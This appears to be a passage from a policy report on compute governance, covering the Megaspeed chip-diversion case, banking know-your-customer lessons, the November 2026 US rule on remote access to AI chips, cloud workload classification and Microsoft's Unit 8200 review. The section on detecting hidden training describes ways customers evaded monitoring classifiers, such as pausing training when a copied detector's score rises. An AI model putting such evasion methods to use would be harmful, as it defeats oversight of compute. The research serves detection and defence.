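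Share ownership also revealed nothing about Megaspeed's financing. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged computer and network equipment to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. If the subsidiary failed to meet certain obligations, Apex would have a claim on the equipment. Such pledges are common in business and do not prove smuggling. But a financier with a claim on the machines may have more influence than a small shareholder, and a 25% or 50% ownership test will not identify that financier. Egan and Heim's question about the source of a customer's money might have identified Apex.

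The more serious allegations remain unproved. US senator Cotton (2025) relied on press reporting when he wrote to the commerce secretary about near-empty offices and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found restricted chips still in their boxes. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for chips. The corporate records that Cheong and Liang describe confirm the pledge but not the alleged transfers.

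Governments have acted without establishing that any diversion took place. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred. The US criminal investigation is open, but Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) had found no public charges by 1 December. Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke local law. Its prime minister said the authorities had investigated Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed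 says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and verify its compliance.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. The public record doesn't show what Nvidia had checked before then. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the company's dealings with Megaspeed "normal and not unusual" in October 2026, and in November he admitted to an affair with Alice Huang. Nothing public shows that the relationship influenced sales, but it is still a good reason for a supplier to have someone independent of its management and sales staff review its largest customers.

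### What banks pay for their checks, and what they catch

Banks have run KYC checks for decades, so their experience is the best available evidence of what AI suppliers could expect. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. These figures cover much more than identity checks, and they come from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and so benefits from high estimates. Much of the cost is fixed, so similar duties would burden small AI suppliers most.

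Authorities recover only a tiny share of criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that governments seized or froze less than 1% of it, probably around 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, found that EU countries confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Any estimate of hidden money is rough, but even if these figures were wrong by a factor of ten, authorities would still be failing to recover most of the money.

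Banks also produce far more warnings than investigators can use. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, 19 US banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in a year and filing about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. Law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of those reports. The true share is probably higher, because the institute lobbies for lighter rules and a bank may never hear that its report helped a case.

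*Global Shell Games* (2014) tested whether firms that set up companies for clients identify those clients, as international standards require. For the experiment, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. A supplier that accepts a company's registration as proof of identity is therefore relying on a check that may not have been done.

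KYC can still be useful. Seizure figures don't count any criminals it deterred, and investigators value the records. The US tax agency's criminal investigators said in 2025 that in about 87% of the cases they had recommended for prosecution over three years, the main suspect appeared in a related bank filing. Banking checks seem to help more with solving crimes than with stopping them in progress. An AI supplier could expect something similar, and a reliable record of who held an account would be valuable after an attack.

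Enforcement made a large difference in banking. US regulators hardly enforced the first reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and banks largely ignored them. Egan and Heim write that reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers split their deposits to stay below the limit, and a developer might split its computing work to stay below a compute threshold. Large banks still fail to comply, and in 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after US authorities found that it had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

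The comparison with banking fits some AI suppliers better than others.

| | Bank | Provider renting out very large clusters | Model provider with online sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers to check | Often millions | Few above a high threshold | Often a very large number |
| What it sees of their activity | Each payment and usually who receives it | Machines and hours, but not necessarily the job | Prompts if it runs the service, but not who sits behind a contractor |
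| Who receives its reports | A national financial intelligence agency | No general US equivalent | No general US equivalent |
| What it can undo | It can sometimes freeze or recover the money | It can switch off the machines, but the customer may already have copied the model | It can refuse the next request, but cannot recall an answer |

Providers of large clusters have the easiest task of the three. They have few customers to examine, each customer spends enough to justify weeks of investigation, and customers' workloads run long enough for the provider to intervene. Model providers are in a worse position than banks. A fraudster may need only one account for an afternoon, and AI suppliers generally lack the legal protection that US banks have when they report a suspicious customer.

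Large banks face the same problem as a supplier that sells through a contractor, because they often hold accounts for smaller foreign banks whose customers they cannot see. US rules require the large bank to assess the smaller one, including how well it checks its own customers, but do not generally require it to identify each of those customers. Anthropic or AWS could similarly ask whether the contractor verifies its clients' legal authority and keeps logs of who uses the tool. This would cost far less than vetting every police force, but someone would need to check occasionally whether the contractor's answers were true.

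## What does the US rule of November 2026 on rented AI chips require?

Checking a customer's identity achieves little unless the supplier has to act on the result. For years, a foreign data centre could usually rent advanced American chips to a customer it knew was a Chinese AI company, even though selling that company the same chips required a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has restricted these rentals since 19 November 2026. In the rule, "super intelligence", a term from an executive order, means AI, so "SI semiconductors" are AI chips.

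### Why renting abroad was legal

US export controls apply to goods. A supplier may need a licence to send an item out of the United States (an export), move it between foreign countries (a re-export), or change its user or use within one foreign country (an in-country transfer). A customer who rents a server receives no goods, because the chip stays where it is. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to export controls, and confirmed this view in 2014.

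This became a serious gap once the United States began restricting AI chip exports in October 2022. From November 2023, suppliers also needed a licence to send the chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. That requirement is still in force, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent chips from an unrelated foreign data centre that had bought them legally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

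In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control where the chips went by publishing the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled the trained parameters of some advanced closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals most of it.

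In its place, BIS (2025) issued a policy statement on training AI models for companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier might need a licence to send chips to a cloud provider, or a cloud provider to reassign chips it already had, if it knew that the resulting model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also told exporters not to "self-blind" by avoiding facts that would trigger the licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that such guidance is not regulation, although it raised what BIS expected of companies. The guidance's main weakness was that a firm renting out raw servers rarely learns whether a customer's model has a military purpose, which is not a criterion in the November rule.

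Congress has meanwhile considered giving BIS explicit power over rentals. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau regulate foreigners' internet or cloud access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate vote is pending, according to The Lobby's bill tracker entry, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate also has its own version, *S. 3519* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

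### Who needs a licence?

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the US if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to a company from Macau or from a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

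A company counts as coming from a listed country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule therefore covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, but apparently not the Shanghai office of a French company. This test is easier to apply than one based on influence, but also easier to avoid, because a company with no parent can move its headquarters.

The rule covers indirect access too, so a data centre can't avoid it by renting to a reseller that serves the Chinese customer. A supplier also can't rely on the exemption that export law often gives to foreign-made products with a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule applies to a controlled US chip even when it is inside a foreign-made server.

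As in the 2024 proposal on customer checks, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a supplier can't escape it by ignoring or avoiding the facts. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* reads the 2025 guidance as a warning to foreign data centres that Chinese clients might use. An exporter that ships thousands of chips to a new company whose only known client is Chinese would be unwise not to ask whether that client will use them. Refusing to ask is much riskier under this standard than under the American law on aiding and abetting.

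BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal. BIS (2026) adopted the same approach in January for sales of certain chips, including NVIDIA's H200, to China itself, so a Chinese company that wants those chips now faces a similar review whether it buys or rents them.

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

Compute is "significant" when it exceeds 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

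Reaching the threshold takes fewer chips when they are newer. BIS's January rule names AMD's MI325X as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP, and NVIDIA's specifications for its B200 imply about 36,000 TPP.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| AMD MI325X | Under 21,000 | At least 572 |
| NVIDIA B200 | About 36,000 | About 334 |

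A business that rents a few servers is far below the threshold, which is itself well below what the leading AI developers use. At full speed, 760 H100s would need about ten months to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and closer to two years at the speeds that real training jobs achieve. The rule therefore covers many companies that are not building the most capable models.

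The threshold measures the size of a cluster, whereas the one that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 measures total computation. A customer with 700 H100s could therefore spend about two years doing as much training as GPT-4 needed without exceeding the new threshold, while a customer that rented 800 for a week would apparently exceed it. Two years is a long time, though, for a company trying to catch up with the leading developers. Measuring size also lets regulators check a cluster before anyone trains a model on it.

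An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips across "linked" data centres, because BIS adds these together. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping compute for customers from listed countries separate from other customers' compute.

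The rule is less clear when the chips belong to different operators. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of two unconnected firms, neither firm exceeds the threshold, and each may be unaware of the other. The rule is also unclear about how a data centre should count several smaller customers from listed countries. It refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies", so a cautious operator would add all their compute together. Morrison Foerster names the counting method as a key issue for the public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

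### What a data centre has to find out

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes looking for owners or controllers in listed countries, even behind intermediaries. For a data centre, this means tracing each large customer to its ultimate parent, asking resellers whom they serve, converting the machines each customer rents into TPP, and keeping a running total across linked sites. The total is easy to calculate because the operator bills for the machines, but getting names from resellers will be harder because they guard their customer lists. An operator that accepts a reseller's refusal and still provides a thousand chips may later struggle to show that it didn't know who was using them.

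The operator also has to keep checking, because the rule covers later changes of use. Suppose a company in Japan buys 2,000 H100s in December 2026 to serve Japanese customers. The exporter investigates, finds no Chinese clients and ships the chips without this licence. In March the Japanese company rents 500 of them, or about 7.9 million TPP, to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. In June the same group rents another 300 through a reseller, bringing its total to about 12.7 million TPP. The Japanese company needs a licence before the June deal, even though no chip has moved and the exporter has done nothing wrong.

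The exporter's responsibility depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. After that, responsibility passes to the owner, the operator or whoever else changes the chips' use. An operator that bought its chips second-hand has the same duty, even if it took no part in the original export. This division is sensible because the company that runs the machines can still refuse a customer or switch the machines off. The exporter must still make its own enquiries before the sale, and a buyer's written promise would not protect it if other evidence contradicted that promise.

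Data centres that were already providing this much compute to companies from listed countries when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every few years. A pending application is not enough, so even an operator that applies promptly depends on BIS to issue the licence before the deadline.

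One exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. No licence is needed for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these harmless compared with other AI. But a cluster used for recommendations can be switched to training a language model the same day. An operator that rents out raw servers would have to rely on the customer's contractual promise or on what it can infer from how the machines are used.

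### Separate licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips sold there may end up with someone else. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

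Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the necessary reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, but it still needs a licence to provide more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer there.

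The worldwide rule depends on what the supplier knows, and a careless or dishonest exporter may never admit to knowing about a Chinese customer. The country licences make up for this weakness by letting BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave, regardless of what the exporter knows. However, many legitimate buyers in the five countries have to wait for permission, and smugglers can try other countries.

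BIS says it will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It threatens them with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and other measures, and threatens to add the companies involved to the Entity List. The rule puts some pressure on Singapore or Brazil to supervise data centres that the US government cannot easily inspect.

### Did BIS have the authority?

BIS told companies for more than a decade that selling cloud computing was not an export, and members of Congress evidently thought BIS needed a new law to change that. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill of that name, says current controls do not "clearly reach" compute rented remotely. An operator could reasonably ask where BIS got the authority for its November rule, since the House had voted in January to give it that power.

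At least formally, the rule regulates the chip rather than the rental. BIS has long required licences for goods that will serve a forbidden end use, and it presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". The Wiley alert takes a similar view and concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely reversing it. This argument is convincing for new shipments, because the exporter is exporting a chip. It is weaker for chips that have been in a foreign data centre for years. For these, BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a "transfer" of the chip, even though the customer never takes possession of it and the old opinions treated such access as a service.

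A company would find it hard to test the point in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from most of the ordinary procedures for challenging regulations. Commerce relied on the same act to put the rule into force before asking for comments. The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the question and would probably also extend BIS's power to rentals inside the United States. The November rule applies only to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad, so it seems to leave a Chinese company free to rent the same chips in Virginia. IAPS warns, though, that the Senate's version of the bill defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

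The rule's authorship has also drawn criticism. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Who wrote the rule could matter in practice, because BIS staff will have to interpret unclear terms that other people chose, but it has no obvious bearing on whether the rule is lawful.

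### Can anyone enforce it?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about enforcement capacity, the choice of countries and the cost of compliance. Enforcement is probably the most serious problem. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't see who is using them from another country. To find out, the inspector needs contracts, payment records and perhaps network logs, which a foreign operator may refuse to hand over. Even a physical inspection may not resolve a case quickly. US agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025, and the criminal investigation was still open about a year and a half later.

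BIS can still have an effect without inspecting every data centre, because large operators need a steady supply of American chips and BIS can cut them off through the Entity List. In its 2025 statement, BIS warned that it might list foreign companies that acted against US security interests, even if they had broken no rule. An established cloud company with billions of dollars in planned purchases will probably comply. A shell company that wants one shipment and expects to disappear has much less to lose, and the rule depends on exporters to recognise it before the sale.

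### Were earlier rentals illegal?

The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster describes as "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave remote access to companies from listed countries. That status probably depends largely on the licence requirement of November 2023, which covers chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If a Malaysian firm bought chips mainly to rent them to one Chinese company, BIS can argue that the chips were for that company all along. The firm can reply that it bought and owned the chips, and that BIS had said cloud access needed no licence.

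BIS's May 2026 guidance allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators that otherwise follow the export rules to keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* interprets this as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. But BIS did not define "bona fide". An operator that applies for a licence before the February deadline also has to disclose business that the government might later call illegal.

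The government has a reasonable case against an operator that hid its customer or acted as a front for it, but a much weaker one against an operator that rented chips openly and relied on the published opinions. Punishing such an operator would also discourage others from disclosing their customers, which BIS needs them to do for the new rule to work.

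## What can a cloud provider learn without reading its customers' data?

To comply with the November 2026 chip rule, a data centre operator has to know how much computing it provides to certain customers, and sometimes what kind of job they are running. Cloud companies generally promise not to open customer content, so they have to rely on other records. Those records give a good measure of a customer's computing use and a fair idea of the type of job, but they show much less about the job's purpose.

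### Bills, meters and support tickets

To run its data centre, a provider has to keep billing records and monitor power and network traffic for faults. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, groups this data by how closely it describes a customer's work, as in the table below.

| Record | What it can reveal | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is and where it connects from | Much of it |
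| Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly, because the provider assigns the machines |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | How hard the machines are working, and whether they share a job | Partly, by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | The type of job and roughly how many operations it took | Partly, at a similar cost |
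| Code, data and settings | What the software does | Providers do not normally collect these |

In six interviews, large and small compute companies told the researchers that providers often already collect the power, traffic and chip data because it helps them tune their services. Providers also meter how much data a customer stores and moves in or out.

Support tickets and emails with account managers are a less technical source, and often the only one in which a customer explains what it is trying to do. If a customer asks for help because its archive of recordings has outgrown its servers, the provider learns what kind of data the customer stores, which it could not have learned from a power meter.

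The paper proposes that regulators use compute providers in four roles:

- As securers, they protect models and data from theft.
- As record keepers, they store usage data, so that investigators can later trace an incident to a customer.
- As verifiers, they check who the customer is, what type of job it is running and how much compute the job takes.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

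Providers already keep records and can close an account within minutes. They can't yet refuse to run one particular model, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it. The paper also treats verification and enforcement separately, since a provider may have to act on evidence from the police, and a regulator may prefer to deal with a violation without cutting off the customer's access.

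The scheme, like Egan and Heim's identity checks, covers only customers with enough compute to build or run the most advanced models, so it would not cover the contractor in the police case.

### A month on 1,000 H100s

The paper uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has performed. The basic method is to multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the rental time in seconds and the utilisation, which is the share of that top speed the job achieves.

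Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and achieves 40% utilisation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training, and 30 days is about 2.6 million seconds:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 million × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The customer has used about a tenth of that. Reaching the threshold would take roughly ten months with the same 1,000 chips, or one month with 10,000. Under the American rule, however, the 1,000 chips come to about 15.8 million TPP, well over the 12 million limit.

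The provider can read every number in this calculation off the bill except the utilisation. If it has no measurements, it can assume 100%, which gives a ceiling of 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips run about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, so a cautious provider would double the ceiling to about 5 × 10²⁴. That is half the EU threshold, so the provider can conclude from the bill alone that this customer did not cross it during the month.

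A provider can't tell from a bill that a customer *did* cross the threshold, because the customer may have divided the computing among twenty small models or used it to answer requests from the public. The provider can narrow the estimate by reading counters in the chips or measuring memory traffic and power. Power is the least precise of these measures because it does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, although calibrating for a particular machine helps.

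A provider also can't tell from its own bills when a customer has divided training among several providers. Egan and Heim hoped to catch this evasion by having providers share information. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total, so that they notice a customer with a very large cluster even if it leaves early. Traffic records might also show a large transfer when the customer moves its unfinished model to another data centre.

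### How training differs from running a model

A provider that knows how much computing a customer used may still need to know whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one (inference). Workload classification means working out the kind of job from usage signals such as power, memory use and traffic.

A cloud provider can distinguish training a model from using it to answer requests without reading customers' data, because the two use hardware differently. To answer a request, a model processes text in one direction, from input to output. In training, the computer also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training needs roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. In large training jobs, thousands of chips calculate at the same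 time, then draw less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. A service that answers the public has no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. It also exchanges more data with the outside world.

Early classifiers could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using data from a supercomputer at MIT. *Governing Through the Cloud* warned against expecting the same accuracy on a commercial cloud. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

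In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested more hardware and more kinds of job. They read nine standard counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine models of NVIDIA chip. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated jobs such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others.

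Even a 3% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong if few customers are dishonest. Suppose 1,000 customers say that they only run finished models, and ten of them are secretly training models. At these rates, the classifier would flag nearly all ten, but also about 30 of the 990 honest customers, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. The published rates come from 30-second samples, so the provider could reduce random errors by watching for longer, but it would still flag an honest customer whose job always resembles training. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask a customer about its job, but not to close its account.

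*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends using classifiers in this way. The provider would first identify the few hardware set-ups large enough to train a leading model and collect examples of different jobs running on them. It would then ask each customer that wants such a set-up what it plans to run, compare the answer with the classifier's result, and investigate if the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

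### Can a customer disguise its training?

Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier. They tried 20 families of disguise, including slowing the chips down, imitating cryptocurrency mining and hiding short bursts of training among long stretches of inference. New disguises often worked at first, but once the researchers added examples of a disguise to the classifier's training data, it recognised that disguise every time.

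In the last round, the researchers gave the evader a copy of the classifier. The evader could run it alongside the hidden job and pause the training whenever the classifier's score rose too high. These attacks escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained the classifier on some of them, it detected between 43% and 87% of the attacks it had not been trained on. A provider that uses a classifier should therefore keep it secret and update it often.

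Jobs that spread disguised training over several chips were much easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging, because nobody trains a leading model on one chip. But the largest test machines had eight chips, and a cluster of thousands may behave differently.

The method also depends on genuine counter readings. A cloud company that monitors its customers usually controls the software that reads the counters, so customers can't easily forge the readings. The company has less control if it rents out bare machines and leaves the operating system to the customer. A regulator that monitors the cloud company has a harder task, because the company could send it old readings from a harmless job. Two other experiments address this problem by measuring electricity use from outside the machine.

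Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. Using five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of job, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then tested four ways of disguising training. For each disguise, they trained the classifier on the other three, and it detected training at least 99% of the time in all but one case. The exception was a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters, mixed with a lot of ordinary inference. The classifier detected this 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% of the time with an extra rule for detecting a brief dip in power when the parameters changed.

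All of these results come from a single chip, and a regulator could not realistically attach a probe to every chip in a large data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore tests whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough. The method looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down, for example because a chip overheats. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two meter readings a second.

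An operator could make the rhythm harder to detect by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most extreme variation hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. These results are the most provisional of the three, because the power data came from a simulation rather than a real data centre. The simulated facility also gave 90% of its AI power to one job, whereas a cloud company's building may serve hundreds of customers at once. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also trigger the detector.

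Disguising training also costs money. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a customer would have to rent the chips for about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Kimpson and colleagues found that the strongest way of hiding from their meter required 93% to 267% more compute to train small models to the same standard. A government with a secret weapons project might pay that, but a company trying to avoid paperwork probably would not, especially if the extra rental time drew more attention to it.

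The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve results by giving a trained model more computing time, and that the computational signatures of the two activities may grow more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model produces many answers and then learns from their scores. A classifier built to detect only traditional training could miss an important part of current model development.

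### Why purpose is so hard to see

Most of the misuse in this field involves running a model, so even a perfect detector of training would miss it. Suppose the contractor in the police case downloads an open-weight Qwen model and runs it on eight rented chips. AWS can see that the chips are busy during office hours and that the load looks like inference. A hospital using the same model to search medical notes could produce almost identical records. The power and traffic data could also stay the same if the analyst stopped tracking journalists and started looking for a burglar.

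*Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that its methods can establish the type and size of a job, but not which data a customer used or what the customer's model can do. Encrypted processing, which hides data even from the company that runs the machines, might one day let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else, though it would still not show whether the police had a warrant.

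A customer's description of its plans helps a provider check the type of job more than its purpose. If a customer says it is running a chatbot but its cluster's usage pattern looks like training, the provider can see the contradiction. The contractor's description was true but vague, so its usage would match it.

Providers can sometimes make a reasonable guess about what a customer is doing by combining usage records with what they know about the customer. Ten thousand terabytes of storage reveals little by itself, but it reveals more if the customer is an intelligence agency, has told the provider's engineers that the files are audio recordings and also buys translation services. Microsoft had roughly this kind of information about one customer.

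### Unit 8200 and the Dutch data centre

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals-intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained.

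According to the report, the project followed a meeting in late 2021 between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but Sariel wanted to keep the whole population's calls. Microsoft engineers built a separate area within Azure for the unit and were soon in daily contact with it. By July 2025, the leaked documents suggest, Microsoft was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio.

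Intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank. Several also said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The Israeli military said it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and in line with international law. After publication it added that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

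The sources and Microsoft disagree about what the company knew. Microsoft said it had never been aware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. An intelligence source said the unit was not supposed to tell Microsoft's Israeli executives exactly what the files were, but had told them it was running out of room for audio. The source added that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out." If this is true, the strongest clue to the purpose came from the customer's conversations with Microsoft's staff rather than from usage metering.

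The volume of data was a much weaker clue. The 11,500-terabyte figure covers the whole Israeli military, and the journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. The same space could also hold nearly four million hours of high-definition video, at three gigabytes an hour, so a technician who saw only the total could not have known that the files were phone calls.

### A review that opened no files

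In May 2025, after earlier reports about its sales to the Israeli military, Microsoft said a first review had found "no evidence to date" that the military had used Azure to harm people in Gaza. After the August reports, Microsoft (2025) announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from a technical consultancy. The company noted that its standard terms prohibit customers from storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

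The reviewers examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the unit's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not access customer content in this type of investigation. The reviewers found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including records of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and the storage and AI services that came with them.

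Smith did not say that Microsoft had confirmed the whole story. Records of storage and AI use can show that the ministry had the means to do what the journalists described, in the country they named, but not whose voices were in the recordings. Microsoft dealt with this gap by asking the ministry. Its final statement, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says that the company discussed the suspension with the ministry and gave it a chance to show that its use complied with the terms of service. This is a fair way to act on incomplete evidence, because a customer knows what is in its files and can explain an innocent use without handing them over.

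The usage records confirmed a suspicion, but only after journalists had raised it. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments." That is true of the recordings, but Microsoft already held its own bills, emails and engineers' notes, and the second review relied on these. The reviewers knew where to look because the journalists had named a military unit, a country and a type of data.

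Microsoft could probably have asked earlier what the data was, without reading any files. It knew that the customer was an intelligence unit, that its storage needs were enormous and that it wanted to keep much of the data outside Israel. A rule requiring someone outside the sales team to review such an account might have prompted the question. Even if the ministry had refused to answer or given a false answer, Microsoft would have had a refusal or a statement that it could compare with what its engineers knew.

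### The data had already gone

The recordings had apparently left the Netherlands before Microsoft acted. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries the Guardian's account, reports that the collection held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit moved it out of the country in early August, within days of the first article. Microsoft disabled the services about seven weeks after that article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to AWS, which would limit the effect of the cut-off. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's request for comment.

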